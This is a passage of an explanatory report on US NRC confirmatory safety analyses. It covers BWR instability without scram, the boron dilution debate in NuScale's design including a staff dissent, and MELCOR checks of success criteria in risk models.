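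Operators' two main remedies are to inject water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons, and to lower the water level in the vessel. They lower the level by reducing the flow of cold feedwater. Once the level falls below the feedwater nozzles, the incoming water also sprays through steam, which warms it. However, violent oscillations can push water backwards out of the core and delay the boron's arrival there.

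A different danger arises if the valves on the main steam lines close, because the steam then goes into a large pool in the containment. If the pool gets too hot to condense more steam safely, operators must open valves to reduce the reactor's pressure, and the core may return to power while they do so. In one NRC calculation that Yarsky describes, operators opened the valves after 600 seconds and the power surged before boron shut the reactor down. *BWR ATWS in the MELLLA+ Domain* (2013) covers such accidents in simulations lasting 2,500 seconds.

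A higher water level helps carry boron into the core if the plant injects it at the bottom of the vessel, but it also raises the power and heats the pool faster. Yarsky could not identify one level as clearly the worst, so the staff planned to analyse three.

### Deciding whether TRACE was fit for the job

The staff used the CSAU procedure to judge whether TRACE and PARCS suited these accidents. They started from two earlier rankings of the physical processes by specialists and changed some entries. One ranking had given stability a low importance in accidents without a scram, because the specialists had been thinking mainly of accidents that raise the pressure, and Yarsky changed it to high.

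The other ranking scored each process from 0 to 100, and Yarsky counted scores of 68 or more as high. He then matched each important process to a model in the codes and graded how well the codes had predicted relevant experiments. The possible grades were excellent, reasonable, minimal and insufficient, and only the first two were good enough.

| Process | Score | Model | Comparison with data |
|---|---|---|---|
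| Effect of steam and water on reactor power | 100 | PARCS | Reasonable to excellent for Peach Bottom and Ringhals |
| Dryout, when a fuel rod loses its film of water | 100 | A choice of correlations | Reasonable for full-size bundles with the Biasi correlation, but worse with another |
| Re-wetting, when water touches the hot rod again | 100 | A correlation for the temperature at which this becomes possible | Reasonable for full-size bundles, minimal in one set of low-pressure tests |
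| Mixing and layering of boron in the vessel | 42, raised to high | No adequate model in TRACE | The staff built a substitute from other features and fitted it to experiments |

The substitute for boron mixing mattered least for the reactor type that Brookhaven later analysed, because that type injects boron above the core. In some older types, boron enters at the bottom and may settle there.

Six processes received a minimal or insufficient grade in at least one comparison. Yarsky still accepted the codes for all six, usually because he considered the bad result less relevant than the good ones. Some of these decisions are easy to defend, such as giving less weight to the low-pressure re-wetting tests, which represented conditions unlike those in this accident.

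Yarsky's treatment of stability is more debatable. In one test of an electrically heated bundle called FRIGG, the flow oscillated but TRACE predicted it would be stable. Yarsky attributed this partly to how the analysts had divided the channel into cells. Unless the fluid crosses about one cell in each time step, the calculation blurs the oscillation, which weakens it and can make an unstable reactor look stable. Analysts can avoid this by using longer cells where the fluid moves faster.

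TRACE matched the FRIGG data much better after analysts changed the cells and the solution method and adjusted the pressure loss at the exit. Adjusting the pressure loss makes this a weaker test, because another analyst would not know what value to use without seeing the data. Ringhals provides better evidence, since the codes predicted the decay ratios of a complete core there with excellent agreement.

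### What Brookhaven calculated

Brookhaven's analysts modelled a General Electric BWR/5 producing 3,988 MW of heat. The NRC's *BWR Anticipated Transients Without Scram in the MELLLA+ Expanded Operating Domain* (2015) gives their results for seven turbine trips. The cases differ in the age of the fuel and in how much of the normal steam flow the plant can send around the stopped turbine (the bypass capacity).

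| Stage of the fuel cycle | Bypass capacity | Highest cladding temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 10% | 2,221 °F (1,216 °C) |
| Beginning | 25% | 2,224 °F (1,218 °C) |
| Beginning | 50% | 2,093 °F (1,145 °C) |
| Beginning | 100% | 2,012 °F (1,100 °C) |
| Peak reactivity | 100% | 2,584 °F (1,418 °C) |
| Peak reactivity, with a correction to the fuel's operating history | 100% | 2,431 °F (1,333 °C) |
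| End of full-power operation | 100% | No significant rise |

Four of the seven cases exceeded 2,200 °F, though two did so by less than 25 °F, a margin too small to be confident about. The last case, which began with 105% of rated flow instead of 85% and had its power concentrated near the top of the core, never oscillated.

The worst case came at peak reactivity, the stage when the fuel could sustain the most power if the control rods weren't holding it back. About 85 seconds after the turbine trip, power oscillations rose above the random noise the analysts had added to trigger them. About 20 seconds later, three successive peaks reached 3,886, 4,712 and 5,082 MW. The last was 27% above the reactor's full power, even though its main pumps had stopped.

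At first, power rose and fell together across the whole core. After about 134 seconds, a second pattern appeared, in which power on one side rose as it fell on the other. Total power shows only part of this swing because the two sides partly cancel out. In the hottest channels, the flow repeatedly reversed.

The analysts assumed that operators would start lowering the water level 110 seconds after the trip and start injecting boron 10 seconds later. But boron began to build up in the core only at about 150 seconds, and the level began to fall only at about 153. By then, the hottest cladding was at its peak temperature. The oscillations stopped after about 230 seconds.

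Cheng, Baek and colleagues conclude in *TRACE/PARCS Analysis of ATWS with Instability for a MELLLA+ BWR/5*, a shorter account of the same work, that the operators' actions were effective. The actions ended the oscillations but came too late to keep the cladding below the limit. The analysts are more cautious about cause and effect in the longer NRC report. The swings in total power began to shrink at about 150 seconds, and they could not tell whether the operators had caused this or the oscillation was just changing from one pattern to another.

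Some of the delay may come from the model of the steam separators above the core. In the TRACE calculation, the separators stored water and then released more than five tonnes of it, which kept the water level up after operators began to lower it. A further study with a simpler separator model showed the level dropping earlier but reached similar overall conclusions.

Brookhaven also found that, at the beginning of the fuel cycle, the oscillations were worse when less steam bypassed the turbine. The pressure was higher, so the incoming water was further below its boiling point. This contradicted the staff's expectation. Yarsky had chosen a turbine trip with the bypass available because it keeps the pressure low, which he expected to make the core least stable. The analysts ran the peak-reactivity cases only with full bypass, so the highest temperature they calculated may not be the highest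 possible.

### When water can no longer touch the metal

The high temperatures depend on a process that Cheng and colleagues describe as a ratchet. The oscillations repeat about every two and a half seconds. When flow in a channel is low, the water film on a rod dries out and the cladding heats up until water returns, wets the metal again and cools it. If the cooling doesn't remove all the heat gained while the rod was dry, the next cycle starts from a higher temperature.

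Eventually the cladding passes the minimum stable film boiling temperature. Above that temperature, a layer of steam keeps liquid water off the metal, even when there is plenty of water in the channel. Steam carries heat away poorly, so the cladding heats up quickly. The analysts describe the cladding as "locked" into film boiling, and it can't re-wet until it cools below that temperature.

A small difference in this threshold between codes could have a large effect on their predictions. In a hypothetical example, the cladding starts at 290 °C. Each dry phase adds 40 °C and each wet phase removes 35 °C, so every peak is 5 °C higher than the last. If one code sets the threshold at 370 °C, the cladding reaches it in the ninth cycle, after about 22 seconds. If another sets it at 390 °C, the cladding reaches it in the 13th cycle, after about 32 seconds. If boron weakened the oscillations during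 those ten seconds, the code with the lower threshold would predict badly overheated fuel, while the other would predict only a series of brief temperature rises.

In Brookhaven's worst case, the hottest cladding alternated between dry and wet for only about five seconds before it stopped rewetting. At the beginning of the fuel cycle, it alternated for about 20 seconds.

The analysts doubted some details of TRACE's heat transfer. The calculated temperature kept climbing at some points on a rod but only oscillated at others, even though the steam and water around them were very similar. The analysts wanted a closer examination but still thought that dryout and failure to re-wet would produce excessive temperatures. The damage might be local even in the worst case. In the bundles they followed most closely, the average rods stayed below 2,200 °F, and only the hot rods, which they had given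 20% more power, exceeded it.

The model of the core may have made the result more pessimistic. To save computing time, the model used 382 flow channels for 764 fuel assemblies, with each channel shared by two assemblies in matching positions. This sharing prevented the pattern of high and low power from rotating, which in a real core might give each hot spot time to cool.

### How far the comparison with TRACG goes

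In the 1990s, the Boiling Water Reactor Owners' Group used TRACG, General Electric's code for these reactors, to study a turbine trip without a scram from the older MELLLA range. According to Yarsky, TRACG predicted large, irregular power oscillations, and the group warned of long periods of heating if operators did nothing. It recommended the same two actions that Brookhaven later simulated.

The two codes therefore agreed on the general course of the accident. Their agreement is weak support, though, because both codes are versions of TRAC, and Brookhaven built its plant model partly from TRACG input files and results supplied by GE Hitachi, General Electric's reactor business.

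The NRC report records one difference. For the end of the fuel cycle, GE Hitachi and PARCS placed the line between the two opposing halves of the core in different positions. This mattered little in Brookhaven's calculation for that stage because the reactor stayed stable.

Neither Yarsky nor Cheng and colleagues give the re-wetting threshold TRACG used or compare the cladding temperatures that TRACE and TRACG calculated for the same accident. Their work shows why two codes could disagree about re-wetting, but it doesn't show whether these two did, or which predicted hotter fuel.

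Running both codes again could show whether the threshold caused their results to differ, but not which threshold was right. For that, the staff needed measurements of a boiling water reactor bundle as it oscillated, dried out and finally failed to re-wet. Most of the re-wetting tests in Yarsky's review instead represented a core refilling after a pipe break.

### The KATHY tests

The NRC obtained those measurements at KATHY, a test facility in Karlstein, Germany, that belongs to the fuel supplier Framatome. The schedule in Saenz's *ATWS-I Rod Bundle Tests* lists the oscillation tests for August and September 2016.

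*NRC ATWS-I Stability Tests with Downskew Axial Power Profile* (Tinkler, Greene and colleagues, 2020) describes tests on a full-scale bundle with most of its heat near the bottom, as in Brookhaven's worst case. In some tests, the experimenters let the flow oscillate and raised the power in steps until the rods failed to re-wet. In others, they added simulated neutronic feedback, so that the heating power changed with conditions in the bundle as it would in a reactor.

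The test conditions were close to those Brookhaven had calculated. The pressure was 7 or 8 MPa, and the water entered 20 or 35 °C below its boiling point. Brookhaven's simulated core oscillated when the water entered more than about 32 °C below boiling. At its most extreme, the flow through the test bundle swung from 13 kg a second upwards to 7 kg a second downwards. In Brookhaven's reactor, natural circulation would give each assembly an average of only about 4.5 kg a second.

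The experimenters let the oscillations grow until the rods failed to re-wet and began to heat up. *Full-scale dryout/rewet instability tests in a BWR rod bundle and TRACE assessment* compares the results with several formulas for the temperature above which rods fail to re-wet. The homogeneous nucleation temperature, at which liquid water turns to steam throughout without a surface or an existing bubble to start it, was a reasonable estimate.

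For water it must be below 374 °C, because liquid water can't exist above that temperature at any ordinary reactor pressure. If the cladding locks at about this point, it does so more than 800 °C below the regulatory limit of 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). A small margin to the threshold is therefore much more worrying than the large margin to the limit would suggest.

TRACE predicted slightly higher cladding temperatures than the tests measured, which makes it less likely that the overheating Brookhaven calculated was just an artefact of the code. But the tests ended in the early stages of heating, so they support the threshold much better than they support the figure of 2,584 °F. They also used a single bundle, which can't reproduce two halves of a core oscillating against each other.

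The tests provide evidence that another code comparison could not, but that evidence came slowly. Brookhaven finished its manuscript in April 2014, the tests took place more than two years later, and the NRC published Tinkler and colleagues' report in 2020. A company applying for a licence would be unlikely to wait that long.

### The effect on licensing

The direct effect on licensing is harder to establish. Brookhaven's stated aim was to show that TRACE and PARCS could analyse these accidents, and Tinkler and colleagues describe the tests as support for more effective confirmatory calculations. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Tinkler and colleagues say that the results led to a new licence condition, a shorter deadline for operators or a change in an approved method.

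In its study, Brookhaven assumed that operators acted at the same times in all seven cases. The hottest cladding locked within seconds of their first step, which suggests that faster action could matter a great deal. To set a deadline, though, the staff would need to repeat the worst case with earlier and later actions and find the latest time that still keeps the cladding from locking.

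## NuScale: diluted coolant and a dissent among the staff

In early 2020 the NRC had almost finished reviewing a small reactor from NuScale Power when members of the ACRS pointed out a problem with its emergency cooling system. The system keeps the fuel under water, but over several hours it also separates the water from the boron dissolved in it, and the diluted water could later restart the chain reaction. NuScale changed the design, and the NRC staff did their own calculations. One of the reviewers, Shanlai Lu, still formally refused to endorse the staff's conclusions.

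### How the coolant separates

According to ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), a plant has up to 12 reactor modules in one large pool of borated water. Each module is a reactor vessel inside a close-fitting steel containment, and produces 160 MW of heat and about 50 MW of electricity. The cooling water circulates without pumps. The core heats the water, which rises through a central chimney (the riser), flows over the top and gives up its heat to coiled steam generator tubes. The cooler, denser water then sinks back to the core through the downcomer, the space between the riser and the vessel wall.

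In an accident, five emergency valves open. Three vent valves let steam escape into the containment, where it condenses on the cold walls. The water collects there and flows back into the downcomer through the other two valves. One valve of each kind is enough, and none needs electric power to open. A second system can remove heat through the steam generators while the emergency valves stay shut. Steam inside the reactor vessel may then condense on the steam generator tubes and drip into the downcomer.

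Boron absorbs neutrons, so operators dissolve it in the water to limit the reaction in fresh fuel, and reduce the amount as the fuel burns. At an ACRS meeting on 2 March 2020, committee member José March-Leuba put the concentration at about 1,000 parts per million early in the fuel cycle and 100 at the end. He asked whether a fresh core would stay shut down without boron after the xenon, another neutron absorber, had decayed, which takes a day or two after shutdown. NuScale's Ben Bristol said it would not. The exchange is in ACRS's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards NuScale Subcommittee* (2020).

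When borated water boils, nearly all the boron stays behind, and the steam condenses as almost pure water. Boron therefore builds up in the core and riser while the downcomer becomes diluted. As long as the water stays where it is, the extra boron helps keep the core shut down. The diluted water becomes dangerous when something pushes it into the core faster than it can mix.

The design has a different weakness at the end of the fuel cycle, when little boron is left to dilute. If the most effective of the 16 control rods fails to go in, the cold core can restart after 24 to 48 hours. Most ACRS members accepted this because the power would reach 2% at most and the fuel would stay cool. Diluted water early in the cycle could raise the power much faster and further.

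### Who noticed it first

The dates suggest that the ACRS, rather than an NRC code run, found the dilution problem. The case would be a better argument for confirmatory analysis if a run had found it.

The staff had been asking related questions for some time. They sent NuScale a request for additional information on 29 May 2018, and NuScale (2019) was still supplementing its answer 18 months later. Megan McCloskey, a NuScale analyst, told the ACRS that the staff's first concern was accidents such as a broken feedwater pipe, which could leave clean water in the containment before the emergency valves opened. The staff also questioned how well the water in the core mixed with the water in the riser above it. Lu (2020), in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, describes raising that question by October 2019. (ECCS stands for emergency core cooling system.)

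March-Leuba was worried that diluted water would collect in the downcomer and enter the core once the flow resumed. At the March meeting he said that the staff had spent most of the review on another possibility, that boron would come out of solution in the core and leave too little in the water.

NuScale had opened a condition report, its internal record of a possible error, on 27 February. McCloskey said this followed "discussions last week". The NRC's *Supervisor's evaluation*, the reply to Lu's dissent, says the condition report came after "ACRS meetings noting the downcomer dilution phenomena". Lu's supervisor had no obvious reason to give the committee credit that belonged to the staff. It is unclear which meeting this was. Lu cites a full committee meeting on 18 February, and the ACRS chronology lists a subcommittee meeting on 19 and 20 February, but both were before the condition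 report.

An ordinary rerun would probably have missed the problem. NuScale used its system code, NRELAP5, to compute the flows of water and steam, and worked out separately where the boron went. If the staff had repeated a pipe break in TRACE and compared water levels and temperatures, the results could have matched while both sides overlooked the diluted water in the downcomer. TRACE can track dissolved boron, but the staff had already found in their work on boiling water reactors that it lacked an adequate model of how boron mixes and settles in the vessel. NuScale's accident analysis also covered only the first 72 hours and assumed that operators did nothing, whereas the diluted water becomes most dangerous when somebody starts to refill the reactor.

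### Holes in the riser

NuScale's main change was to put holes in the riser wall. When the water level drops below the top of the riser, the normal circulation stops and condensing steam starts to dilute the downcomer. The holes let borated water pass from the riser into the downcomer and keep the two mixed. NuScale also added low reactor pressure as a trigger for the emergency valves and lowered the containment water level at which they open.

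The committee was not convinced at first. In April, before NuScale submitted its main updates, March-Leuba objected that the modified design depended on ten valves all working, which he called "10 single failure points", according to Greentech Media's *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project*. On 1 June the ACRS wrote that it could not reach a final conclusion on the design's safety until NuScale resolved the dilution problem to the committee's satisfaction. A month later, the staff replied in the NRC's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020) that they acknowledged the committee's viewpoint.

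By late July the ACRS agreed that the changes worked for the period before the emergency valves open. NuScale had used a pessimistic method to show that the downcomer would keep enough boron to prevent a restart, and the NRC staff confirmed the company's analyses out to 72 hours in their evaluation.

But once the emergency valves open, the water level falls below the holes, which then stop working. The ACRS estimated that within a few hours the water in the downcomer would become too dilute to keep the core shut down. This would happen in a range of accidents that the plant has to withstand, including small pipe breaks.

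### The leak that uncovered the holes

The staff's own calculation concerned leaks too small to count as loss-of-coolant accidents. NRC rules normally require a system that can replace the water lost through such a leak. NuScale asked for an exemption because its module could withstand such a leak without that system.

At an audit on 11 May 2020, NuScale argued that operators would manage a small leak by following the plant's operating limits, and proposed an analysis based on normal conditions. The staff refused, because they wanted calculations that allowed for uncertainties and assumed no help from operators or from the chemical and volume control system, which adds and removes water in normal operation. NuScale ran these calculations and found that the riser holes would stay under water in every case until the emergency valves opened.

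The staff disagreed with parts of that analysis and did their own. They found one case in which the holes could uncover too early. It combined three unfavourable conditions:

- a break of 0.9% in the line that carries water out of the reactor to the control system;
- a pool at 65 °F, the coldest the operating limits allow, where the normal figure is 100 °F;
- emergency valves that open according to the pressure difference across them, with the manufacturing tolerances at their least favourable.

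This is the clearest example in the NuScale review of an independent calculation contradicting the company's result. Accident analyses normally assume that the most effective control rod is stuck outside the core. The staff dropped that assumption for this one case instead of asking for a design change, and with all 16 rods in, the core had enough margin to stay shut down. The supervisor agreed because the combination was so unlikely and the calculation supported an exemption.

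That is a reasonable argument about probability, but dropping the assumption of a stuck rod makes the analysis much less conservative. Bristol had told the ACRS that one stuck rod represents a sixteenth of NuScale's capacity to keep the reactor shut down, whereas a large reactor has 53 rods or more. The staff also resolved the discrepancy themselves, by changing what they required, although under the 2016 job aid NuScale would have resolved it on the docket. The supervisor's account mentions no further question to the company about it.

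Lu gave a different account, saying that the staff relaxed their requirements because NuScale claimed operators could use the control system to add boron, even though the staff's own calculation showed that the holes might become uncovered. The NRC supervisor denied this and pointed out that both the exemption request and the staff's evaluation excluded any help from the control system.

### What the research office took from TRACE

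The NRC's research office examined whether the flow could become unstable by itself and carry diluted water into the core. In one mechanism, called geysering, steam bubbles in the riser condense against a cold wall and collapse. Water then rushes in from below to fill the space.

The research office took only one result from TRACE, the temperature difference between the riser and the downcomer, and worked through the rest of this sequence by hand. The analysts calculated how fast steam would condense at that temperature difference, converted the lost volume into a flow of water, and worked out the largest effect this flow could have on the chain reaction. The extra flow was so small that it would probably go unnoticed. At worst, geysering might cause short pulses of power that would not damage the fuel.

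A hand calculation like this is quick, and a reviewer can check every step. It also avoids relying on TRACE to simulate mixing that the code may not model well. But an error in the temperature difference would affect every later step, and the calculation covers only the mechanism the analysts thought of.

NuScale considered another type of oscillation, in which hot water suddenly turns to steam as the pressure falls. It concluded that this oscillation would mix the water in the core with the water below it, reducing the danger. Neither NuScale nor the staff counted on this benefit.

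### Lu's dissent

NRC employees who disagree with a document that the agency is about to issue can refuse to concur. Under NRC's *Implementation Guidance for NCP* (the non-concurrence process), they complete a form with their reasons and proposed alternatives, ideally within a week of saying they will do so. Lu, who worked in the division that reviewed the reactor's safety systems, wrote a report dated 6 July 2020 to support such a form. Lu stated at the start that the report was a personal view.

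The first argument concerned accidents in which operators take no action after the emergency valves open. NuScale assumed complete mixing between the core and the lower part of the riser, so boron carried upwards would always come back. Lu treated the two regions as separate volumes and assumed that 95% of the borated water returned. In this calculation the core restarted after about 9 hours with one control rod stuck out, or about 20 hours with all the rods in.

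A simplified calculation shows why five percentage points matter. Suppose 95% of the boron that rises out of the core comes back each time the core's water turns over. After 14 turnovers the core has $0.95^{14}$, or 49%, of its original boron. If 99% came back each time, it would still have 87%, and with perfect mixing it would lose nothing. A real riser would return more boron as its own concentration rose, so these figures exaggerate the loss. Even so, a small change in the assumed mixing can determine whether the analysis shows the reactor staying shut down.

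Lu's second argument was about operators, who have to refill the reactor after an accident and could do so by three routes. Lu and several colleagues calculated what would happen if the operators began refilling it an hour after the emergency valves opened.

| Route | What the calculations suggested |
|---|---|
| Cold water sprayed into the steam space at the top of the reactor vessel | The steam condenses and the pressure falls. Diluted water replaces all the water in the core in under 60 seconds |
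| Water pumped into the containment at 100 gallons a minute | The rising level pushes diluted water into the core, which fills with it in about 15 minutes |
| Cold water injected into the riser | Steam bubbles collapse and draw diluted water upwards, with large oscillations. Lu wanted further study of the consequences |

For the first two routes, Lu estimated that the diluted water would add about 21 dollars of reactivity. Reactivity measures how far a core is from a steady chain reaction. If $k$ is the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the generation before, then

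$$\text{reactivity in dollars} = \frac{k-1}{k\,\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of neutrons that appear with a delay, about 0.65% in fresh uranium fuel. At zero dollars the chain reaction is steady. Between zero and one dollar the power grows, but only as fast as the delayed neutrons allow, which normally leaves seconds or longer to respond. Above one dollar, a condition engineers call prompt criticality, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons. The power can then multiply many times in a fraction of a second, until the heating of the fuel slows the reaction.

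A reactor that has shut down starts below zero reactivity, so adding 21 dollars of reactivity would leave it less than 21 dollars above zero. In a hypothetical example, a core that starts at minus 15 dollars would reach plus 6 if nothing counteracted the change, while one that starts at minus 25 would stay shut down. The effect also depends on how quickly the reactivity is added. Over 60 seconds, 21 dollars is 35 cents a second, but over 15 minutes it is only about 2 cents a second, which gives the heating of the fuel more time to limit the power. Lu expected the spray to destroy the core, but said the staff were still reviewing these preliminary results.

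The calculations were also less independent than a TRACE run with a new input model. Some were done by hand, and the computer runs used NuScale's own code, NRELAP5, and its model of the module. The calculations could still show that the company had left out an important case.

Lu then estimated how often this could damage a core. The emergency valves would open at least once in 1,000 years of operation, there would be enough boron for the problem to arise during a third of the fuel cycle, and operators would start the wrong system between once in 1,000 times and once in 100. Multiplying these factors gives between one core damage accident in 3 million years and one in 300,000. Lu gives the upper end as one in 30,000, which is ten times higher. The difference might come from the words "at least" in the first factor, but the report does not explain it.

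Lu concluded that the staff should not approve the analysis and that NuScale should add a system to supply boron automatically after an accident. Lu thought the company could do this without delaying the review.

### The supervisor's reply

| Lu's objection | Reply in the NRC evaluation |
|---|---|
| NuScale recognised dilution too late, after it had settled its list of important physical processes | It was late, but NuScale then analysed the affected accidents and the staff reviewed the results |
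| NuScale relied on a Finnish experiment, VEERA, with a 12-foot fuel bundle and only 0.1 m of water above it. NuScale's core is 6 feet tall, with 10 feet of water above | NuScale used the experiment only to show that boron mixes well wherever water boils. It worked out the height at which boiling starts from its own reactor analyses |
| NuScale's formula for boron lost with the steam gives about half the loss found in two other sets of data | At low temperatures, those data represent the theoretical maximum loss, which the reactor would not approach. NuScale also added an allowance for uncertainty |
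| The accident analysis should include injection by operators | Operators would have to take several deliberate steps. That would be an error, which belongs in the risk assessment |
| The risk assessment ignored dilution | The original one did, but the staff considered dilution before reaching their conclusion |
| NuScale should add a boron system | The design does not need one, and the NRC should not choose between possible designs for an applicant |

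The answer on VEERA is convincing if NuScale used the experiment only in that limited way, but the one on boron lost with the steam is less complete. NuScale had shown that it could tolerate a considerably higher loss, but the supervisor conceded that even that higher loss did not cover the two sets of data Lu cited. The staff's case therefore depends on their judgement that those data do not apply.

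The reply relied on further work by the research office to address injection by operators. The office's hand calculations indicated that cold water injected into the riser could possibly make the core prompt critical, which partly supports Lu. But the office thought this required a long series of failures. A small pipe would have to break, every means of inserting the control rods would have to fail, and the emergency valves would have to fail while operators somehow lowered the pressure another way. The operators would then have to inject water much faster than the normal 22 gallons a minute, although NuScale had added a warning about dilution to its application for whoever writes the plant's procedures.

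The research office believed that even a partial insertion of the rods would probably prevent prompt criticality, while Lu believed that diluted water could restart the reactor with every rod in. The supervisor's reply did not include a figure to compare with the 21 dollars, so it is hard to tell how far apart the two calculations were.

Much of the disagreement is about mixing. In a boiling pool, water rises in some places and sinks in others, so borated water from the riser should keep returning to the core and mixing with whatever enters from below. The research office found evidence of such recirculation in experiments with large pipes, fuel bundles and scaled reactor systems, and could think of nothing that would prevent it in NuScale's reactor. This makes a sudden slug of unmixed clean water less plausible. But Lu also expected mixing and disputed whether it would be complete, and evidence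 of recirculation does not establish whether 95% or 100% of the boron comes back.

NuScale's analysis allowed for some of this uncertainty. At the staff's request, NuScale calculated whether the core would restart under a pessimistic assumption about how much boron remained below the boiling region, and found that it would not. Lu considered this better than assuming perfect mixing throughout, but thought NuScale might have made the unmixed region too short.

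No calculation could have determined whether an operator's error belongs in the main accident analysis, because that is a question about the rules. The supervisor's position follows the NRC's usual division of work, but it is weak here because the risk assessment, which was supposed to cover such errors, had left out dilution.

### What the ACRS decided

On 29 July 2020 the ACRS found reasonable assurance that companies could build and operate the reactor without undue risk, and recommended that the NRC issue the staff's final safety evaluation. But it did not consider the dilution problem solved, and asked to review a recovery strategy for such an accident once a company applied to build a plant.

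The ACRS disagreed with the staff about the risk assessment. The staff had concluded that dilution would not lead to core damage and that NuScale did not need to update its assessment. The committee wanted further analysis that included operator errors. Instruments in the module cannot show where the boron is, so operators would have to refill the reactor without knowing how dilute the downcomer had become.

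NuScale's assessment had also identified two human actions as particularly important for safety: starting to inject water into the reactor vessel and starting to flood the containment. Both protect the core if it is running short of water. But they are also among the actions that Lu feared could push diluted water into the core, so forbidding them outright would create another risk.

In a memo of 19 October, *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (March-Leuba, 2020), March-Leuba described what he thought was missing. As operators refill the reactor, the water eventually reaches the top of the riser and normal circulation restarts. The flow into the core then increases sharply, and the water has less time to mix. Diluted water may still be around the steam generators, where the narrow passages hinder mixing, and the renewed flow could sweep it into the core.

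He described three ways this might happen. Water added to the containment might restart the core, and the resulting steam would swell the water in the riser until it overflowed. The core might stay shut down during the refilling, but circulation might then resume while some diluted water remained. Or operators might inject borated water only into the riser, leaving diluted water around the steam generators. To his knowledge, neither NuScale nor the staff had fully analysed any of these.

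March-Leuba also objected to how the staff had presented their evidence. The staff had based their reply to the committee on two papers from the research office, but had not covered the results in detail in their safety evaluation or their presentations to the committee. The committee therefore had little chance to question the calculations. He accepted that a full analysis could wait until a company had designed the rest of the plant, but he wanted it done before the NRC licensed the plant.

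In a letter of 4 November, the ACRS (2020) rejected the staff's response to three of the committee's conclusions on boron and said it would return to the subject when a company applied to use the design. By then the committee and the staff both supported approval but still disagreed about how much analysis the problem needed.

### Oscillations in the steam generators

The committee was also divided over the steam generators. Water boils inside their coiled tubes, and changes in the amount of steam can make the flow swing back and forth, as in the core of a boiling water reactor. Engineers call these swings density wave oscillations.

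The concern was damage to the tubes, which separate the reactor's water from the steam that goes to the turbine. The ACRS found that NuScale had not sufficiently validated the steam generators' performance, and also worried about accelerated wear of the tubes. Some members thought NuScale should finish this work before receiving any approval.

The staff approved the rest of the design but withheld finality from the steam generators, so the NRC could examine them again in a later application. They did the same for part of the radiation shielding and for possible leaks from the containment gas sampling system. The ACRS supported this, but expected some uncertainty to remain until someone had built, tested and run a module. The NRC thus postponed its judgement on the steam generators until it had better evidence, but accepted the analysis of the diluted water over the objections of one of its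 own reviewers.

### The more powerful US460

NuScale's next design, the US460, which the NRC approved in May 2025, produces 77 MW of electricity per module instead of 50. It has an ECCS supplemental boron system, which stores boron in the containment so that condensed steam can dissolve it and carry it back to the reactor. Lu had proposed something similar in 2020, which the supervisor had called unnecessary. NuScale may have had other reasons to add the system, since each module now produces 250 MW of heat instead of 160 from a core of the same size.

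The riser now has holes at two heights. During the review, NuScale gave the staff the holes' flow areas and loss coefficients in an answer that the NRC published. The loss coefficient is 2.8 for the lower holes. For the upper holes, it is 5.75 in one direction and 4.75 in the other. An analyst would need these numbers to build an input model.

NuScale's answer describes its own calculations of boron transport. It shows that the staff had the details needed to test those calculations, but not that they ran TRACE or any other code. NuScale also submitted a method for predicting when the steam generator oscillations begin. Approval of the US460 does not by itself show how far the staff independently checked either analysis.

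## MELCOR checks on the assumptions in plant risk models

A risk assessment can miss an accident, as NuScale's first one missed boron dilution. It can also include an accident but be wrong about how much equipment the plant needs to survive it. The NRC has its own risk models of American plants, but it took most of the equipment assumptions in them from the companies' models. In reports published between 2011 and 2020, its research office used MELCOR to test some of these assumptions.

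### How a risk model counts accidents

A probabilistic risk model starts with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and an estimate of how often it happens. It then branches at each safety function. The pumps start or they don't, and the operators act in time or they don't. Each path through the branches is a sequence, which ends with the core either safe or damaged. The expected frequency of core damage is the sum over all the sequences that end badly:

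$$F = \sum_i f_i\,p_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the frequency of the initiating event and $p_i$ the probability of the failures that follow it.

For each path, analysts use a success criterion to decide whether the core survives. The criterion is the least equipment that must work, or the latest time operators can act, to prevent core damage.

Suppose a pressurised water reactor loses all the water supply to its steam generators, which normally carry away the core's heat. Operators can still cool the core by "feed and bleed", in which a high-pressure pump pushes cold water into the reactor and a relief valve lets hot water and steam out. The plant has two relief valves, and each fails to open once in 100 attempts. The chance of failure is $1-0.99^2$, or about 2%, if the core needs both valves, but only $0.01^2$, or 0.01%, if it needs one. The number of valves assumed necessary therefore changes the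 estimated risk from the valves by a factor of about 200. The real difference would be smaller, because one fault can disable both valves and because pumps and operators can fail too.

The NRC uses its standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) models to judge how serious an inspection finding or equipment failure was. A wrong criterion in a model could lead the agency to overreact to a minor fault or overlook a serious one.

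### Borrowed criteria

Dennis, Campbell and Helton (2018), in *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Success Criteria in NRC's PRA Models*, explain why the success criteria differed. Some companies derived theirs from pessimistic licensing analyses and others from realistic calculations, and assumptions varied within each type. Plants that should behave alike in an accident therefore had different criteria, and these inconsistencies carried over into the NRC's models.

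The agency had known about the problem for some time but lacked the means to refine the criteria, according to NRC's *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Specific Success Criteria* (2011). It started with two plants because it already had detailed MELCOR models of them from an earlier study of severe accidents. Corson, Helton and colleagues (2016) and Campbell, Dennis and colleagues (2020) continued the work in two further reports with the same main title.

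| Year | Plant | Reactor type | Main accidents studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Surry | Pressurised water, three cooling loops | Pipe breaks, loss of all feedwater, broken steam generator tubes, loss of AC power |
| 2011 | Peach Bottom | Boiling water | Stuck-open relief valve, loss of AC power |
| 2016 | Byron 1 | Pressurised water, four cooling loops | Pipe breaks, loss of a DC supply and feedwater, broken steam generator tubes, loss of cooling during shutdown |
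| 2020 | Duane Arnold | Boiling water | Weakened high-pressure injection, loss of AC power, injection after the containment fails |

This is an unusual kind of confirmatory analysis, because the staff were checking assumptions in their own models and no application depended on the answer. The NRC warned companies not to use the 2011 results in their risk-based submissions.

The staff chose accidents that would show the least equipment needed, rather than the most probable accidents. They modeled pumps as switched off and often assumed that operators did almost nothing. For Duane Arnold, Dennis and colleagues planned to vary, among other things, how many relief valves open, when the operators act, how long the batteries last and how much water leaks from pump seals. They also questioned the usual practice of ending a sequence after 24 hours, and planned to examine what a plant would need to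 last 48 or 72 hours.

### Deciding when the core is damaged

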